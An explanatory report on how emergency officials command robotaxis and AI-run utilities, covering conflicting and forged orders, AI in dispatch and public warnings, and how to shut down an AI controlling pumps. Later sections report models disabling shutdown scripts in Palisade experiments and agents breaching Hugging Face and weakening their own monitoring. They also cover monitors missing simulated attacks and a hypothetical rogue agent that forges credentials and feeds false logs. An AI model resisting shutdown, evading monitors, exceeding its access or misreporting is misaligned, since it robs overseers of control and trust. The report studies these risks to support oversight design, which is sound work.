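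When a fire captain orders 12 cars to leave, an automatic "received" is of little use. The captain needs to know that 11 have left and that the last one is stuck behind a hose, so that someone can go and move it. Similarly, if the health department orders a waterworks to close its river intake, the operator should confirm from the flow meter that river water has stopped coming in, not just that the valve received the command.

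### What California's rules achieve

The emergency rules took effect on 1 July 2026. A company must answer officials within 30 seconds, both on its hotline and through a voice device in the car. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of the vehicle regulator's rules, requires companies to certify all this for their passenger cars when they apply for a deployment permit.

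The two-minute limit applies to the company's message to its fleet, not to the cars' departure. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one could drive into the gas leak before the company's deadline.

The California DMV's April announcement describes the rule more strictly, saying that cars inside a zone "must exit" and that no others may enter. The text that the California DMV (2026) marked up in January shows that an earlier draft was closer to this, prohibiting driving in a zone until the agency that declared it allowed traffic to resume. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777, and the DMV agreed.

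A zone now ends when its time runs out, unless an official extends it. A captain busy with a fire may forget to extend it, and the cars will come back. Under the draft, a captain might have forgotten to lift the order, which would have kept cars off a few streets overnight, but that seems less harmful. A company can avoid both problems by calling the issuer ten minutes before the zone expires and keeping its cars out until somebody answers. Neither the law nor the final rules provide a way to cancel a zone early, for example if someone types 20 hours instead of 2.

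Cities also have to prepare. Once an official asks to use the system, a company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to explain how to send it messages, so a city that first asks on the day of a wildfire may be able to reach the company only by telephone.

There is little evidence so far on how well companies comply. *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, cites at least 31 reports by the city's firefighters of robotaxis obstructing emergency operations since April 2025, but nearly all of that period was before the rules applied. KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that on 9 July the federal road safety regulator told companies to stop blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month.

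The state regulator has shown that it will restrict a company. It barred Waymo from freeways this autumn after cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). But there seem to be no public figures on how many geofencing messages officials have sent or how long cars took to leave.

A second state law, SB 1246, will add to these duties from 1 July 2028. The governor has signed it, and CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) gives its filing date as 30 September. Companies will have to send technicians to the scene when officials ask and report their response times every quarter. If a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, the fine can reach $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

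The 30-minute limit is generous enough that a repeat of an August 2025 incident might not draw a fine. A driverless car got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

SB 1246 also lets traffic and parking enforcement staff give orders to driverless cars, which is sensible because they are often the first to reach a blocked street. But as more people gain this power, it matters more that there are no rules on which orders take priority or how to verify that an order is authentic. KQED reported in July that a bill in Congress would create a similar hotline and geofencing process nationwide and have the federal regulator develop emergency standards. Those standards would be a good place to add the missing rules.

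### When two orders conflict

Suppose a police officer signals a driverless taxi to stop while the fire department orders all cars to clear the street. If the taxi obeys the newest order, the outcome depends on which message happened to arrive last. A company could agree on rules like these with the city beforehand:

1. No order overrides the car's own protection against hitting people.
2. An order that protects life comes before one that manages traffic.
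3. The official who can see the car decides its next few metres. The incident commander decides where it goes after that.
4. A later order from the same issuer replaces an earlier one, going by when the issuer sent it and not by when it arrived.
5. If the conflict remains, the car moves to the kerb if it safely can, and a person at the company calls both issuers.

In the example, the officer may have stopped the taxi because firefighters are dragging a hose across the road. The taxi waits because driving on would endanger them, then leaves the street once the officer waves it through, so it obeys both orders. If the company had relied only on a list of ranks, with fire above police, the taxi might have driven over the hose.

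The third rule has a weakness, because an officer at the junction may not know that gas is spreading towards it. The company should therefore relay the commander's warning to the officer through the car's speaker.

A machine must also be able to refuse an instruction and explain why. An official who gets no reply can't tell a refusal from a lost message and will probably waste time repeating the order. Smith raised the possibility that during the blackout, Waymo's assistants could still reach the cars but the cars accepted none of their suggestions, though nobody has shown that this happened.

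Some orders conflict only after a while. Suppose the health department orders the water utility to close its river intake because of a chemical spill, and the fire department orders it to maintain full pressure for a large fire. The utility's 1,000-cubic-metre tank is 60% full and must keep 150 cubic metres in reserve, which leaves 450 to use. At 5 cubic metres a minute, the utility can obey both orders for 90 minutes.

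The AI can help most here by calculating that time and reporting it to both departments immediately. They can then look for a tanker or another source, or decide whether hydrants may use untreated water if the utility can keep it out of homes. The AI should leave that decision to them.

### Forged orders and lost links

AB 1777 allows messages to be sent by any "commonly available" method, which presumably includes a phone call or an email. It does so with good reason, since a firefighter at a burning building may have only a phone, but anyone else can call too. The state's rules require cars to meet industry standards against "false vehicle control commands", but it is unclear whether this covers a caller who deceives the company's staff.

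The proof an order needs should depend on the harm a forged one could do. A forged order to avoid two streets for ten minutes would send a few passengers on a detour, so the company can obey at once and check the order while the cars reroute. A forged order to enter a closed street or reopen a river intake could kill people, so the recipient has to check it before obeying.

The response to an order should also depend on the order's size. Suppose a caller who claims to be a fire dispatcher tells the company to stop all 800 of its cars in the city. Stopping them in their lanes would block fire engines. The person who answers should instead stop new trips from starting, which does little harm, while a colleague calls the dispatch centre on a number already on file, because callers can fake the number that appears on the display.

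A digital signature is stronger and quicker, but it only shows whose account sent the order. A real dispatcher can still outline the wrong streets, and a thief can use a stolen login. An attacker might copy a genuine order and send it again the next day, which is another reason to number and date each one. An LLM agent at a utility should never treat text in an email or web page as an order, however official it looks, because attackers hide instructions there.

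Losing the link creates a different problem. The two-minute rule is no help to a car that never receives the message. The state's rules require a redundant communications network and a description of what the car can do if the link fails, but they leave the behaviour to the company. Sensible defaults would be:

- A car outside a zone keeps avoiding it, even after the expiry time, until it has contact again.
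- A car inside a zone leaves by the planned route if the way is clear, and otherwise parks off the road.
- If a car does not acknowledge an order within two minutes, the company tells the official where it last was, so that a crew can look for it.

These defaults have to be in the car before the link fails. AB 1777 also gives police and firefighters access to a car's manual override, if it has one. The river intake has a simpler default. If it is closed when the link fails, it stays closed until an operator gets there, provided someone is watching the tank.

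### AI on emergency calls

AI also helps produce urgent guidance for dispatchers and callers. It may transcribe or translate a call, suggest how urgent it is, or handle a non-emergency call by itself, and each of these uses can fail in a different way.

An automatic transcript can contain words that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. This happened more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, and their longer pauses seemed to contribute. A caller who is choking or having a stroke may also leave long silences. The tests date from 2023 and newer systems may do much better, but a dispatcher should still be able to replay the audio.

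Translation quality can vary greatly between languages. In a 2021 study, Taira and colleagues had volunteers judge Google Translate's versions of hospital discharge instructions. The translations kept the overall meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. Current models are far better than that tool, and the gap is probably smaller. A centre should still test each language its callers speak, with local place names and noisy recordings, because a wrong house number in an otherwise fluent translation sends the ambulance to the wrong place. It should also keep human interpreters available.

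An AI answering a non-emergency line should transfer the caller to a person when it detects possible danger, when the caller asks, or when it has failed to understand the caller twice in a row. The transfer should include a recording or summary so the caller doesn't have to start again. During a storm, many of these calls may reach the same few dispatchers at once, so the centre has to include transfers when it plans for peak load.

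### Accurate alerts that did not change much

Triage has the best evidence, because researchers in Copenhagen tested an AI's alerts in a randomised trial (Blomberg and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2021). The software came from Corti, whose prompts Seattle's dispatchers now use. It analysed 169,049 emergency calls between September 2018 and December 2019 and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw alerts for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

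| | Alert shown | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The counts are consistent with anything from slight harm to an improvement of almost 7 points, so the trial does not prove that alerts are useless. The software on its own recognised 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts, so judging by accuracy alone, it should have helped a lot.

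One reason it didn't is that dispatchers without an alert had already recognised all but 32 of the 336 arrests the software flagged. Another may be that only one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed arrest, which gives dispatchers good reason to doubt the next alert.

An invented example shows how accuracy and benefit come apart. Out of 1,000 cardiac arrests, dispatchers alone recognise 800 and the AI alone recognises 850:

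| | AI flags the arrest | AI does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher alone recognises it | 750 | 50 |
| Dispatcher alone misses it | 100 | 100 |

The AI can help only with the 100 arrests that it flags and the dispatcher would miss. If dispatchers act on 40% of those alerts, they recognise 40 more arrests. The AI can also do harm in the 50 arrests that it misses and the dispatcher would recognise. If dispatchers drop their correct suspicion in 10% of these because the AI is silent, they lose 5. Recognition therefore rises from 80% to 83.5%, although the AI alone recognises 85%. If dispatchers trusted the AI enough to drop half of the 50, the gain would shrink to 1.5 points.

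A centre therefore needs to know what its dispatchers do with and without the AI. It can copy the Copenhagen design by hiding the alert in a random half of calls for some months. Nobody knows whether the alert works until someone has tested it, so hiding it for a trial is not clearly unethical.

The newer US deployments have not produced this kind of evidence. Their reported results are staff time saved, calls handled or calls flagged, and Seattle's rise in nurse-line transfers doesn't show that patients did better. These figures reasonably support using AI to take calls about a crash that has already been reported, but not letting it decide who gets an ambulance. The EU's high-risk rules should at least produce better records once they apply.

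### False, missed and late warnings

A false public warning frightens people, may send them onto dangerous roads and makes some of them ignore the next warning. A missed or late warning leaves people in danger. Failing to warn of a real danger is usually much worse than a false alarm, but the right time to send a warning depends on how much harm a short delay would cause.

Suppose a sensor at the waterworks suggests that a chemical has reached the mains. A false "do not drink" warning would cost the town $200,000 in closed businesses and bottled water. If the chemical is real and nobody warns the town, illness will cost $10 million. These figures are invented. If there were no way to check, the utility should send the warning once the probability *p* that the chemical is real satisfies

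*p* × 10,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 200,000,

which means about 2% or more.

Now suppose that an operator can settle the question with a hand-held test in 30 minutes, and that waiting this long causes $1 million of illness if the chemical is real. Sending at once is better only if

*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 200,000,

or above about 17%. Between 2% and 17%, the operator should run the test first, but the utility should send the warning if the test turns out to be impossible. Above 17%, it should warn people now and test afterwards.

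The utility can work out these thresholds before an emergency. If false alarms damage trust, it can add an estimate of that harm to the $200,000. An evacuation needs separate figures because people can die while leaving.

### Hawaii and Los Angeles

The best-known false alert of recent years did not involve AI. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating that this was not a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift. The recorded script included both the word "exercise" and the words "this is not a drill", and the officer who sent the alert later claimed to have believed that it was not a drill. The same officer also approved the software prompt to confirm the alert.

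The agency knew within minutes that there was no missile. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not send a notice that it was false. The agency had no correction ready and was unsure whether it needed federal permission to send one. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County meant to send an evacuation warning to residents near the Kenneth Fire, but it reached phones across the county of almost 10 million people. An investigation by Representative Robert Garcia's office found that staff had marked the right area but the federal alert system had not received it, possibly because of a network fault. AI did not cause the failure. The warning didn't name a place, so people far from the fire couldn't tell it wasn't meant for them. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but phones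 received more mistaken alerts over the next day.

The same county had also sent a warning far too late that week. The Eaton Fire started on the evening of 7 January, and western Altadena got its first evacuation order at about 3:25 the next morning, roughly nine hours later. Nearly all of the people who died in the fire were in that area. Adding approval steps in response to the mistaken alerts might make late warnings more likely.

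An AI could repeat these mistakes by taking a drill for a real attack, or by writing a good message that then goes to the wrong area. Reviewing the wording would catch neither mistake. The Los Angeles error would have been obvious if the software had displayed the area the federal system had received and the number of people in it.

### Language models as authors of warnings

Few published tests seem to have examined warnings written by language models, and none appears to have measured whether the warnings led people to act sooner or more safely. Two incidents show what can go wrong. SFGATE reported that during the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, the chatbot Grok wrongly told some users that Hawaii's warning was over. In April 2025, the US National Weather Service paused its automated translations for several weeks because its contract with the AI company Lilt had lapsed, and it had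 no adequate substitute.

The strongest argument for AI drafting is speed. An LLM can turn one verified set of facts into a phone alert, a radio script and a web page in several languages within a minute, and can check that none of them omits the location. Disaster research has long found that a good warning includes its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. Tired staff leave some of these out, as happened in the Los Angeles alert.

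A short message leaves no room for a mistake. Some older US phones show only 90 characters, which is just enough for:

"Town Water: DO NOT DRINK tap water north of Mill St. Boiling won't help. Update 8 pm."

If chemicals contaminate a water supply, an AI model writing the public notice might tell people to boil their water, because boil-water notices are much more common than notices about chemicals. Boiling kills germs but leaves many chemicals in the water and can concentrate some of them. The advice should therefore come from a text that health officials have approved, with the AI filling in only the place and the time.

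Before using such a tool, an agency could test it on 200 invented emergencies, some with missing or contradictory facts. Reviewers would count the wrong places, wrong advice and invented details in its messages. Speakers of each language would then read the messages and say what they would do, because even an accurate message can lead people to do the wrong thing.

### Releasing and withdrawing a message

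A utility or emergency agency could use this procedure. The times are examples.

1. **Draft.** The AI may draft a message from facts that staff have entered or confirmed. It uses approved advice and marks any missing fact as missing. Drills run on a separate system that cannot reach the public.
2. **Preview.** The screen shows the message as a phone will display it, a map of the area that the alert system has actually received, and the number of people inside. The software blocks the message if the area is empty or covers the whole county, unless someone deliberately chooses that.
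3. **Approve.** The shift operator and a duty manager both agree. The manager checks the hazard with a different source, such as the fire crew at the scene, because two people who read the same screen can make the same mistake. If people are in immediate danger and the manager does not answer within three minutes, the operator may send the message alone.
4. **Confirm.** Staff check test phones inside and outside the area. If the phones inside show nothing, they switch to sirens, radio or door-to-door visits.
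5. **Update or withdraw.** The operator has a correction ready before the warning goes out.

A system may send a prepared message without human approval only if the delay would lead to deaths. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, works this way because people may have only seconds before the shaking starts. In December 2025 it warned of a large earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The speed is worth such false alarms if they stay rare, since people lose very little by taking cover under a table for a minute.

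At the waterworks, a leak of chlorine gas might qualify for an automatic public warning. If two independent gas detectors both exceed a set level, a conventional controller could sound a siren, send one fixed message to homes within 500 metres, and then call the operator. People would have approved the trigger, the text and the area months earlier. An LLM should have no part in the decision and no way to change the message. An order to evacuate the whole town should not be sent automatically, because there is usually time for a person to decide and a false order could cause crashes.

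Who may withdraw a warning depends on why it is being withdrawn. If the operator sent a drill by mistake or chose the wrong area, the operator should be able to correct it alone, within five minutes. If the danger may have passed, two people must agree that it has, and one of them needs fresh evidence, because a false all-clear can be deadlier than a false alarm. The AI may draft the correction or the all-clear but should not send it.

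The correction should go through every channel that carried the warning and to everyone who may have received it. It also has to repeat the warning for people still in danger. In a case like the one in Los Angeles, "Disregard the last alert" would be correct for most of the county but could kill people near the fire.

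## Shutting the AI down safely

An operator can correct a mistaken alert by sending another message. Switching off an AI that runs a pump takes more work, because something else then has to run the pump. If the operator just cuts power to the AI's computer, the PLC may keep following its last command and go on filling a tank that is already full.

### Five steps, usually in this order

At the water utility, a shutdown might go like this:

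1. **Hold new actions.** The PLC finishes or reverses any change already under way and then ignores the AI. Staff cancel whatever the AI has scheduled for later, such as a pump start at midnight.
2. **Bring outputs to safe values.** The PLC moves the pump from 88% speed to a steady 70%. At 5 points a minute, this takes about four minutes.
3. **Hand control to the fallback.** The PLC's old rule about 40 and 90 takes over, and the operator checks the flow meter to see that the pump is following it.
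4. **Revoke credentials and network access.** Staff disable the AI's passwords, keys and open sessions, and those of any other agents it started.
5. **Stop the software, and its power if necessary.** Staff copy the logs first, because investigators will need them.

Revoking the AI's credentials comes fourth because finding them all takes time, and once the PLC has blocked the AI's commands, a pump that nothing controls is more urgent. The AI's account may also supply readings that the operator needs on screen during the handover.

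CISA recommends adding the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI to the site's existing safety and incident procedures. An operator dealing with a burst water main then has one set of instructions to follow.

Some situations call for a different order:

| Situation | What comes first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is about to injure someone | Stop the machine | The AI can wait |
| An agent is actively doing harm, such as muting alarms or logging in to other sites | Block its commands, credentials and network access together | Every minute adds to the damage |
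| The AI only advises | Stop the software | It controls no equipment, though someone has to replace its forecasts |
| The fallback is out of order | Hold outputs at safe values while an operator takes over by hand | Nothing else is ready to run the pump |

If an agent is doing harm, staff should cut it off first, because asking it to finish its work tidily gives it more time to act. The PLC then has to carry out the second and third steps by itself, so engineers must have programmed it to do so whenever the AI's signal disappears.

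Some commercial products handle the fourth step. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This could work well for an agent that handles work orders, but it would not bring a pump to a safe speed, so a utility would still have to build the first three steps.

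### What machine builders mean by a stop

Engineers settled a similar question for factory machines long before AI agents existed. IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots summarises in *Stop Categories*. The table's last column applies them to the utility's pump.

| Category | What happens | At the pump |
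|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motor loses power immediately | The pump coasts to a halt, perhaps with a pressure surge |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | The pump slows over a minute and then switches off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The pump stands still, ready to restart |

The sensor maker wenglor explains in *Stop Category* that stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for an emergency shutdown, but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the motor could presumably start again by mistake.

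An emergency stop doesn't have to cut the power immediately. According to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*, the US standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, once restricted emergency stops to category 0, but its 2002 revision also allowed category 1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, so a heavy machine's parts keep moving until friction stops them, whereas a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has stopped.

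Two of the rules that the motor manufacturer Kollmorgen lists in *Stop and emergency stop function* carry over well to AI. A stop has priority over a start, so the AI should not be able to override the operator's stop. Resetting the stop must not create a hazard, so commands that the AI queued during the stop must not all go through when the operator releases it.

These categories describe motors, but stopping the AI usually shouldn't stop the pump, so the designer has to decide separately what happens to the software and to each machine. The AI's computer can safely lose power without warning once the PLC is in control.

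### A time budget for the tank

Suppose the AI should have stopped the pump when the utility's 1,000-cubic-metre tank reached 90%, but the pump keeps running. The tank has room for another 100 cubic metres. If water enters 2.5 cubic metres a minute faster than the town uses it, the tank overflows in

100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 minutes.

An alarm sounds if the pump is still running five minutes after the tank passes 90%. The operator then calls a manager, and they take 10 minutes to agree to stop the AI. Handover takes another 15, because the operator has to look up the procedure. The total is 30 minutes, which leaves 10 to spare.

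When the pumps run hardest and the town uses little water, the tank might gain 5 cubic metres a minute and overflow in 20 minutes. The same response would then come 10 minutes too late. The utility can fix this without new equipment. If the operator is authorized in advance to stop the AI, the decision takes 1 minute, and regular practice might cut the handover to 10 minutes.

| Minutes | Ordinary flow | Peak flow | Peak flow, with authority and practice |
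|---|---|---|---|
| Time until overflow | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Handover | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Total response | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| Margin | 10 | −10 | 4 |

If handovers average 10 minutes in practice but the slowest took 14, another handover that slow would use up the whole four-minute margin, so the utility should plan with the slowest recorded time. Stopping the pump at 85% instead of 90% would also add 50 cubic metres of room, or 10 minutes at peak flow, but would leave the town with a little less water in reserve for a fire.

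The choice of alarm also affects the margin. At ordinary flow, the tank's high-level alarm, set at 93%, sounds only after 12 minutes. If the utility relied on that alarm alone, the first response in the table would take 37 minutes, leaving a margin of 3 minutes.

The tank should also have an independent switch that stops the pump before the tank overflows. But a switch like this failed at Buncefield when it was needed, so staff still need a budget for doing the job themselves.

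The oil industry already plans this way. API 2350, its standard for preventing petroleum tank overfills, uses a response time that PROCESS Worldwide defines as the time to detect the level, trigger an alarm and stop filling. If an owner hasn't calculated this time for a tank, the default minimum is 60, 45, 30 or 15 minutes, depending on the tank's category, according to Inspenet. Only the 15-minute default would fit into the 20 minutes at peak flow. The standard doesn't apply to water tanks, but a utility could reasonably borrow the method.

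According to EPA guidance on oil tanks (2024), the causes of overfills include untrained staff, poor maintenance and badly implemented procedures, and varying flow rates can make overfills worse. A time budget based on average flow would not account for this variation.

### Who may stop the AI, and on what signal

Written authority saves those nine minutes only if operators are willing to use it. An operator who expects to spend the next morning explaining a needless stop will probably call the manager anyway. The utility should therefore name a second person on each shift who can stop the AI when the operator is busy, and let field technicians stop it at the station where they are working.

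Some signals should lead to a stop without any discussion. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety or performance limit. At the utility, the list might include:

- The pump is still running five minutes after it should have stopped.
- Two independent level gauges differ by more than 5 percentage points, and the AI relies on one of them.
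- The AI tries to change an alarm, a log or the stop mechanism.
- The operator cannot explain within two minutes why a valve or pump has moved.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its own agents. When its monitoring software flags dangerous behaviour, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reported. OpenAI introduced the rule after its agents compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that breach.

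Thirty minutes is too long for the tank, which allows only 20 at peak flow. Detection and a practised handover take 15 of those, so the operator has at most 5 to rule out a false alarm. Each owner should calculate this limit for its own equipment. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases, and a utility can do the same wherever its fallback is good enough that a false stop would do no harm.

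### A stop that the AI cannot change and outsiders cannot misuse

The simplest stop at the waterworks is a physical switch wired to the PLC. While the switch is on, the PLC accepts the AI's commands. If the operator turns it off or somebody cuts the wire, the PLC rejects them and starts the fallback. The AI has no account that can reprogram the PLC, and the stop signal doesn't pass through the AI's software or network. A light on the control panel, driven by the PLC, shows whether the stop has worked.

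An AI could still interfere indirectly by giving the operator false information. If it falsely reports that the pump has stopped, the operator may see no reason to use the switch. At least one trigger should therefore use an instrument that the AI cannot read or write to, such as a separate float switch with its own alarm.

Attackers may also want to use the stop to remove the AI during a storm, when staff are busiest. The best protection is a good fallback, because an attacker who can only force the system back to the PLC's old rule gains very little. The switch in the control room should need no password, since operators may have to use it in a hurry. A remote stop needs more protection, such as a second person's agreement or a call back to a known number. Each pumping station should have its own stop credentials, so that nobody can use one stolen password to stop the AI everywhere.

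A switch held by the AI's developer would carry a larger version of this risk. A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down high-risk AI systems, according to IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*. DW explains that they would do this by disabling or throttling technical processes, not with a physical switch. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea.

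A switch that lets a developer suspend its model could cause real harm to infrastructure, though that headline goes too far. If 100 waterworks use the same model and the developer suspends it, all 100 lose it at once, perhaps in a heatwave. That risk is a reason to require a fallback at each site and to warn operators before a suspension when there is time. It is only a weak argument against having a switch, because a model that is dangerous at 100 waterworks needs to stop at all of them. Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues in IDM that a kill switch should be the last resort, after limits on what each agent may do and clear accountability for the people who deploy it.

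### Drills with a stopwatch

Every shift team should practise the shutdown, perhaps once a quarter, because a written procedure can't show how long a handover takes at 3 a.m. The team should record four times: when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, when somebody decided to stop the AI, and when the flow meter showed that the fallback was in control. The first drills should take place on a quiet day with a second operator watching the plant. Once those go well, the utility can try a drill on a busy evening.

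Some drills should deliberately include complications, such as the usual operator being at lunch, the AI reporting that everything is normal, or the fallback failing to start. In one drill, a caller who claims to work for the supplier should ask the operator to leave the AI running, and the operator passes by stopping it anyway.

If the slowest total exceeds the time budget, the utility should reduce what the AI may do until a later drill meets the budget, because recording the times does not itself reduce the risk.

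### When nobody dares to switch it off

All of this assumes the service can manage without the AI. Suppose AI runs a utility's 12 pumping stations, and two operators can each take one station off AI control in 10 minutes. A bad software update then affects all 12 stations at peak flow. After detection and a quick decision, the operators have 14 minutes before the tanks overflow, so they can save two stations and the other ten overflow. An operator who knows this may well leave a faulty AI running.

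A utility can become dependent on an AI gradually. The AI works well, so the utility doesn't replace an operator who retires, nobody tests the old PLC program after a new pump arrives, and the maintenance team starts to plan its week around the AI's forecasts. Each step saves money. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. It also recommends an inventory of other components that rely on the AI, which would at least show how far the dependence has gone. New York's regulator seems to share the concern, since the headline of Utility Dive's report on its September order mentions a risk in "growing dependency".

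Commercial pressure can have the same effect. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the AI risk campaign website If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is hard to get AI companies to turn off systems that earn revenue, and that these companies have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. A public utility earns no revenue from its AI, but it may face similar pressure if it has already spent the savings.

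Partial shutdown can make the decision easier. The operator can stop the AI from taking its most dangerous action, such as adjusting the chlorine dose, and let it keep forecasting demand. The utility can also move stations to the fallback one at a time, starting with those whose tanks have the least room. Partial shutdown suits an AI whose forecasts are getting worse, but not an agent that is breaking into other systems, since it could use any account it keeps to do harm.

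A firmer protection is to limit from the start how many stations depend on operators. In the example, at most two stations may rely on an operator for their handover, and the other ten need an automatic fallback. If one operator might be absent, only one station may rely on a person. The utility should base the limit on the slowest drill and recalculate it before adding stations or cutting staff.

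The utility can test all this during normal service by running one station without the AI each week. Each station is then tested about four times a year, and operators stay in practice. If the AI saves electricity evenly across the stations, the utility loses only about a twelfth of the savings.

A tested fallback should be a condition of deployment, which Montana's first draft came close to requiring. This condition may be hard to meet where there is no good alternative to the AI. An electricity network with thousands of small solar and battery sites may be too complex to run by hand, and maintaining an old control system that nobody uses is expensive. But the fallback does not have to work as well as the AI. It may use more electricity, or supply homes and hospitals but not factories, provided it avoids serious harm until the AI is working again. If even that is impossible, the owner should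 not give the AI control, because there would be no safe way to respond to a fault in it.

An owner who discovers too late that the utility depends on the AI can't solve the problem by switching it off. The owner should immediately stop expanding the AI's authority, and engineers should add independent limits on its most dangerous commands. They can then restore the fallback one station at a time, starting with the one that supplies the hospital. The utility will probably need extra operators in the meantime, and paying them will offset some of the earlier savings.

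### Evidence that models interfere with shutdown

A shutdown mechanism that depends on the AI's cooperation is poorly designed, because software can crash even if the model is cooperative. Experiments with LLM agents also suggest that models may not always cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists getting around shutdown mechanisms to continue a task among the behaviours attributed to AI models.

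In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, even when instructed not to interfere. In some setups this happened in up to 97% of runs.

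Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated an early version of this experiment and suggested a less alarming explanation. The models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. On this reading, the models had resisted mostly to complete their task, rather than to survive.

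Other researchers explain recent incidents outside such experiments similarly. Poltorak reports in *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave* that Lili Su, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, attributes them to gaps in training and human configuration errors, not to malicious intent. Her explanation fits much of what companies have disclosed, though OpenAI could not fully explain why its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

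If an agent interfered with its shutdown because an instruction was ambiguous, a clearer one may prevent it. Every agent at a utility should have an explicit instruction that a stop command takes priority over its task. The cause matters much less for the design of the stop itself, because the operator is left with the same broken shutdown script whether the agent disabled it to finish a report or to preserve itself. The Palisade experiments used toy problems and models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent would interfere at a waterworks. A small learned controller that can only output a pump speed cannot interfere with its shutdown.

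The evidence on detection is more worrying for the time budget. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. The nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. The simulated attacks were designed to be hard to detect, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, a utility should not count on another AI to raise the alarm within five minutes, and the gauges at the tank should be able to trigger a stop without it.

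### Cutting the electricity to a runaway AI

People often suggest cutting the power as a last resort against an AI that has escaped its operators' control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do this fast enough.

They place a power cut at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

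| Response | Who acts | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
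| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

The scenario involves a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. It deliberately stops short of a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly override legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials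 for itself and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gave the developer no control over it.

The scenario is invented, and a power cut matters in it only if the five earlier responses fail. Colgan and colleagues answer that a capable AI could make them fail by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. That is a fair point about an AI working against its operators, but in an ordinary malfunction, a data centre operator who sees good evidence of the problem will probably switch the computers off voluntarily.

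The paper identifies five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power. One is that the hardware can be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can run at many more sites, and these are smaller and easier to overlook. Another is on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The paper also points to several legal and institutional uncertainties.

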